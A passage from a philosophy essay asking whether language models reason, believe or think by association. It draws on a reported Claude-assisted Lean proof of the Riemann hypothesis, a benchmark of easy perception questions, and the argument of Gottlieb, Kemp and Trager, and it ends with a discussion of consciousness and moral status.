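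- Several separately written checking programs accept every step.

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checking program accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind it.

Alpöge published no explanation in English. An AI had written one, but he thought it unreadable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said it ran to about 60,000 pages.

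### What the mathematician contributed

Alpöge did much more than type in the problem. He had spent years preparing to work on it. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the part of the real problem that corresponded to that setting. He and Claude worked on it for months.

Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it in areas of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered. It also made important suggestions. The proof uses a construction called a theta lift many times in a row, and Claude proposed using it $\sqrt{X}$ times for a sum with $X$ terms. The account of who did what comes mainly from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much each contributed.

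In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of claims about AI, calls the result amazing but says that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have achieved it alone. He adds that a machine with general intelligence would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. This is a reasonable point about generality, but it doesn't show that Claude was not reasoning, since a doctoral student may need years of guidance and still do a great deal of thinking.

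Models don't always need so much help. Quanta Magazine compared Alpöge's months of guidance with the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

### Reasoning without a good explanation

Salvaggio describes a speaker who can explain astrophysics fluently without having mastered it. In the Riemann case, Claude and Alpöge had a correct proof but no readable explanation of it. The proof's correctness does not depend on good writing, and nobody accepted it for sounding clever.

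A checker shows only that a proof is valid, so we still have to ask whether something that does not reason could have produced it. Copying is very unlikely, because no accepted proof existed. Blind search is not a serious possibility either. Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, has since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines. Even if each of those lines were a choice between only two options, there would be

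$$2^{76{,}000}\approx 10^{22{,}878}$$

possible versions. Lean can reject an invalid step immediately, which makes a search much easier, but it cannot say which valid steps will lead to the theorem. Something had to choose a route through a vast number of correct but useless steps, and Alpöge alone could not have chosen all of it. This is strong evidence that Claude did part of the reasoning, at least if reasoning means reaching new conclusions that follow from what one already has.

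The proof is weaker evidence that Claude understands what it proved. Rewriting 17 million lines as 76,000 takes some grasp of which parts matter, but people worked on that too. Even mathematicians, who know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, are still finding out why. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, relies on thirteen assumptions that it does not fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of one essential estimate. These are drafts from the first two weeks, and better explanations will probably follow.

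The result is also little evidence of ability in other subjects. Williams (2026) suggests in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Questions that people find easy

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, researchers at Google published a test of much simpler abilities, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). They wrote 544 questions that are easy to explain and easy for people to answer, and chose ones that would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

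The questions come in families of four similar ones. The researchers asked 18 models each question several times. The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the questions in a family.

Most tests of AI reward a model for being right once, or for being right at least once in several attempts. If a model has a chance $p$ of giving the right answer and its mistakes are random, then over four attempts

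$$P(\text{right at least once})=1-(1-p)^4,\qquad P(\text{right every time})=p^4$$

With $p=0.97$, the chance of being right at least once is over 99.999 per cent, and the chance of being right every time is about 89 per cent. So a fall from 97 to 86 per cent is roughly what occasional mistakes would produce, and doesn't reveal a separate weakness. But it shows how often those mistakes would matter to someone who needs a model to be right every time. Some of the other models did much worse. Across all 18, the gap between being right at least once and being right every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

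About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. If a person with poor eyesight miscounted the mugs, we would not conclude that they can't reason. The failures are therefore better evidence of poor perception than of poor reasoning. They still bear on the claim of general intelligence, because almost anyone can count mugs in a picture, and doing so doesn't require a body that moves.

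The test is also relevant to belief. A model that answers one question correctly and a very similar one incorrectly may not have a settled view. If the best models answered most of the 544 questions at random, we would have little reason to credit them with beliefs about the subjects of those questions. They are right nearly every time, so they pass this test for most simple subjects. However, consistency is not enough for belief, because a calculator is also consistent.

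People make mistakes too, but usually in ways others can anticipate. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi said that models make mistakes of a completely different kind from people's. Another reader pointed out that a philosophy professor can roughly tell you which of their answers are likely to be wrong, and thought that nobody could predict this for a language model. This unpredictability matters more for deciding when to trust a model than for deciding whether it thinks. But someone who cannot predict a model's failures should be careful about assuming that a model with one ability also has another, even one that seems much easier.

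### The argument from rationality

The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that ChatGPT does not think at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out their argument in this form:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore language models do not think.

The argument is valid, because if thinking would make models both rational and not rational, they cannot be thinking. Stoljar and Zhang call a system rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from support the conclusion. They defend the first premise by imagining something whose beliefs never support one another. They say it would be better to conclude that it doesn't think than that it thinks extremely badly.

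Stoljar and Zhang support the second premise by considering what a model's beliefs would be about. A model learned which pieces of text tend to follow which, so they think its starting beliefs could only be about text. Suppose it infers "Paris is in France" from "the word 'France' usually follows 'Paris is in'". They think the inference fails because the premise is about words and the conclusion is about a city. If the conclusion is also only about words, the inference may be correct, but then the model is thinking about words and not the world.

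This example is less clear than they suggest. If every atlas says Paris is in France, that is a good reason to believe it, because people who write atlases usually know where cities are. Facts about text can therefore support conclusions about the world. The Othello network also counts against the idea that a model can represent only which symbols go together.

The Riemann proof is an even harder case for the second premise. Each step follows from earlier ones by strict rules, so the inferences written in it are correct whether we describe them as about numbers or about symbols. Even if Claude reasoned only about symbols, as Stoljar and Zhang could say, choosing a long series of symbols that proves a theorem would still be complex thought. They could also say that Claude made no inferences and only produced text in which others can find some, but they would need a new argument for that.

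*Humanity's First Exam* doesn't support the premise either. Stoljar and Zhang require only that most inferences be correct, and they accept that people often reason badly. A model that answers 97 per cent of easy questions correctly might not be perfectly rational, but their standard doesn't require it to be.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise instead. They point out that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a student's homework concludes that the student reasoned badly, not that the student didn't reason. So if models were irrational, in the sense of making mostly bad inferences, they would still be thinking. This argument is convincing about irrational models, but language models might be like rocks, which are neither rational nor irrational.

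### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that models may think only by association, which would fall between reasoning and not thinking. People think this way when the word "Paris" brings "France" to mind. One thought sets off another because the two have become linked, without any rule or reason. The researchers don't claim that models think, but they conclude that if models do, they probably think only by association.

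They illustrate association with someone who eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and is then sick. The smell of lutefisk now makes this person feel ill. It doesn't help to learn that poison was to blame and not the fish. Only two things weaken such a link:

- Extinction, which means meeting one thing repeatedly without the other. If a bell always comes before a dog's food, the dog salivates when it hears the bell. If the bell keeps ringing and no food comes, the dog eventually stops.
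- Counterconditioning, which means attaching the opposite value to something, for example by giving a dog a shock whenever it tries to leave the yard.

An inference, by contrast, can change when someone offers a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore propose a test. If extinction and counterconditioning are the only ways to directly change how a system moves from one thought to another, the system is probably associating.

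They apply this test to several ways of changing what a model does. Further training on text is like extinction, because a model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop if it reads enough text in which the words rarely appear together. Training with people's ratings is like counterconditioning, because low scores teach a model not to tell users their questions are stupid. A setting called temperature makes a model's choice of words more or less random, but it doesn't act on any particular thought.

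The remaining way is conversation, where Gottlieb and colleagues' case is weakest. If a user writes that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model may stop calling it the capital of Texas, which looks like a response to a reason. Models can also learn a rule from examples in a prompt. A model given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7 will pair 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this does not look much like association.

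They reply that acting for a reason requires believing it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are presumably stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. So a model cannot come to believe what a user has just told it, and therefore cannot act for that reason.

But people don't need a lasting memory to respond to a reason. Someone with severe amnesia can hear that it is raining, pick up an umbrella and forget the conversation a few minutes later. Until then, their brain activity held the information, and a model's internal activity could do the same during a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, as well as lasting beliefs. Their argument does show that telling a chatbot something usually leaves the model unchanged once the conversation ends.

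They also consider whether it is enough for a conversation to direct a model's attention to the right things. They reply that attention is rational only when an inference guides it, so we would first have to know whether models make inferences. That may be true, but it leaves open whether models make inferences or only associate.

How a system learned something also doesn't show which kind of thinking it now does. Children learn long division partly because teachers mark some answers right and others wrong. This is a little like counterconditioning, but a child who has learned the method is following a rule.

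Pure association, which links things that have occurred together, does not explain the Riemann proof well, because a proof depends on exactly how each statement relates to the ones before it. Lean would reject the proof if a single link were wrong. Alpöge also suggested which situation to look at, and Claude's part of the argument depended on that suggestion. If he made the suggestion in ordinary conversation, no training was involved.

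Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that Claude proposed steps by association and that Lean and Alpöge threw out the bad ones. The three together would then have reasoned, although Claude itself had not. They make a similar point about sight, in which a person's visual system makes inferences that the person does not. We can't rule out this explanation without a record of how Claude found each step. But it requires Claude's associations to be good enough to find useful steps in very long and unfamiliar arguments, and it is hard to say how associations that good differ from reasoning. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, whose view Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, thinks inference is a refined form of association, with no sharp line between them.

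*Humanity's First Exam* gives slightly more support to the idea that models rely on association. A system that did so might answer one question correctly and fail on a similar one, because small changes would trigger different associations. The weaker models were very inconsistent in this way, but the best ones were much less so. Most wrong answers came from visual perception tasks.

There is good evidence that the best models can do a wide range of tasks and respond to reasons within a conversation. It is less clear that they have beliefs. Gottlieb and colleagues cite Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024), who found it plausible that language models represent the world but reached no firm conclusion about whether these representations amount to beliefs and desires. Whether models understand anything depends even more on the definition of understanding. Chen and colleagues think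 having a model of the world requires only being able to say what would happen if things were different. By that standard, today's models understand a good deal, though a follower of Searle would reject it.

### Consciousness and moral status

None of this shows that a model is conscious. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can happen entirely without consciousness, and people seem to think this way sometimes, as when the answer to a problem comes to someone who has stopped working on it. A valid proof is not evidence that finding it felt like anything. A model's mistakes in vision or arithmetic are not evidence that it feels nothing either, since animals that cannot count may still feel pain.

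Moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, is a separate question. Many philosophers think it depends on being able to suffer, or on having a life that can go well or badly. Hardly anyone thinks a newborn baby matters less because it cannot prove theorems. On this view, even a machine that reasoned better than every mathematician could lack moral status if it had no experiences.

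Some Kantian philosophers connect moral status with reason instead, and they might take the Riemann proof more seriously. But for Kant, a rational being must also be able to set its own aims, and the aim here came from Alpöge, who had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student.
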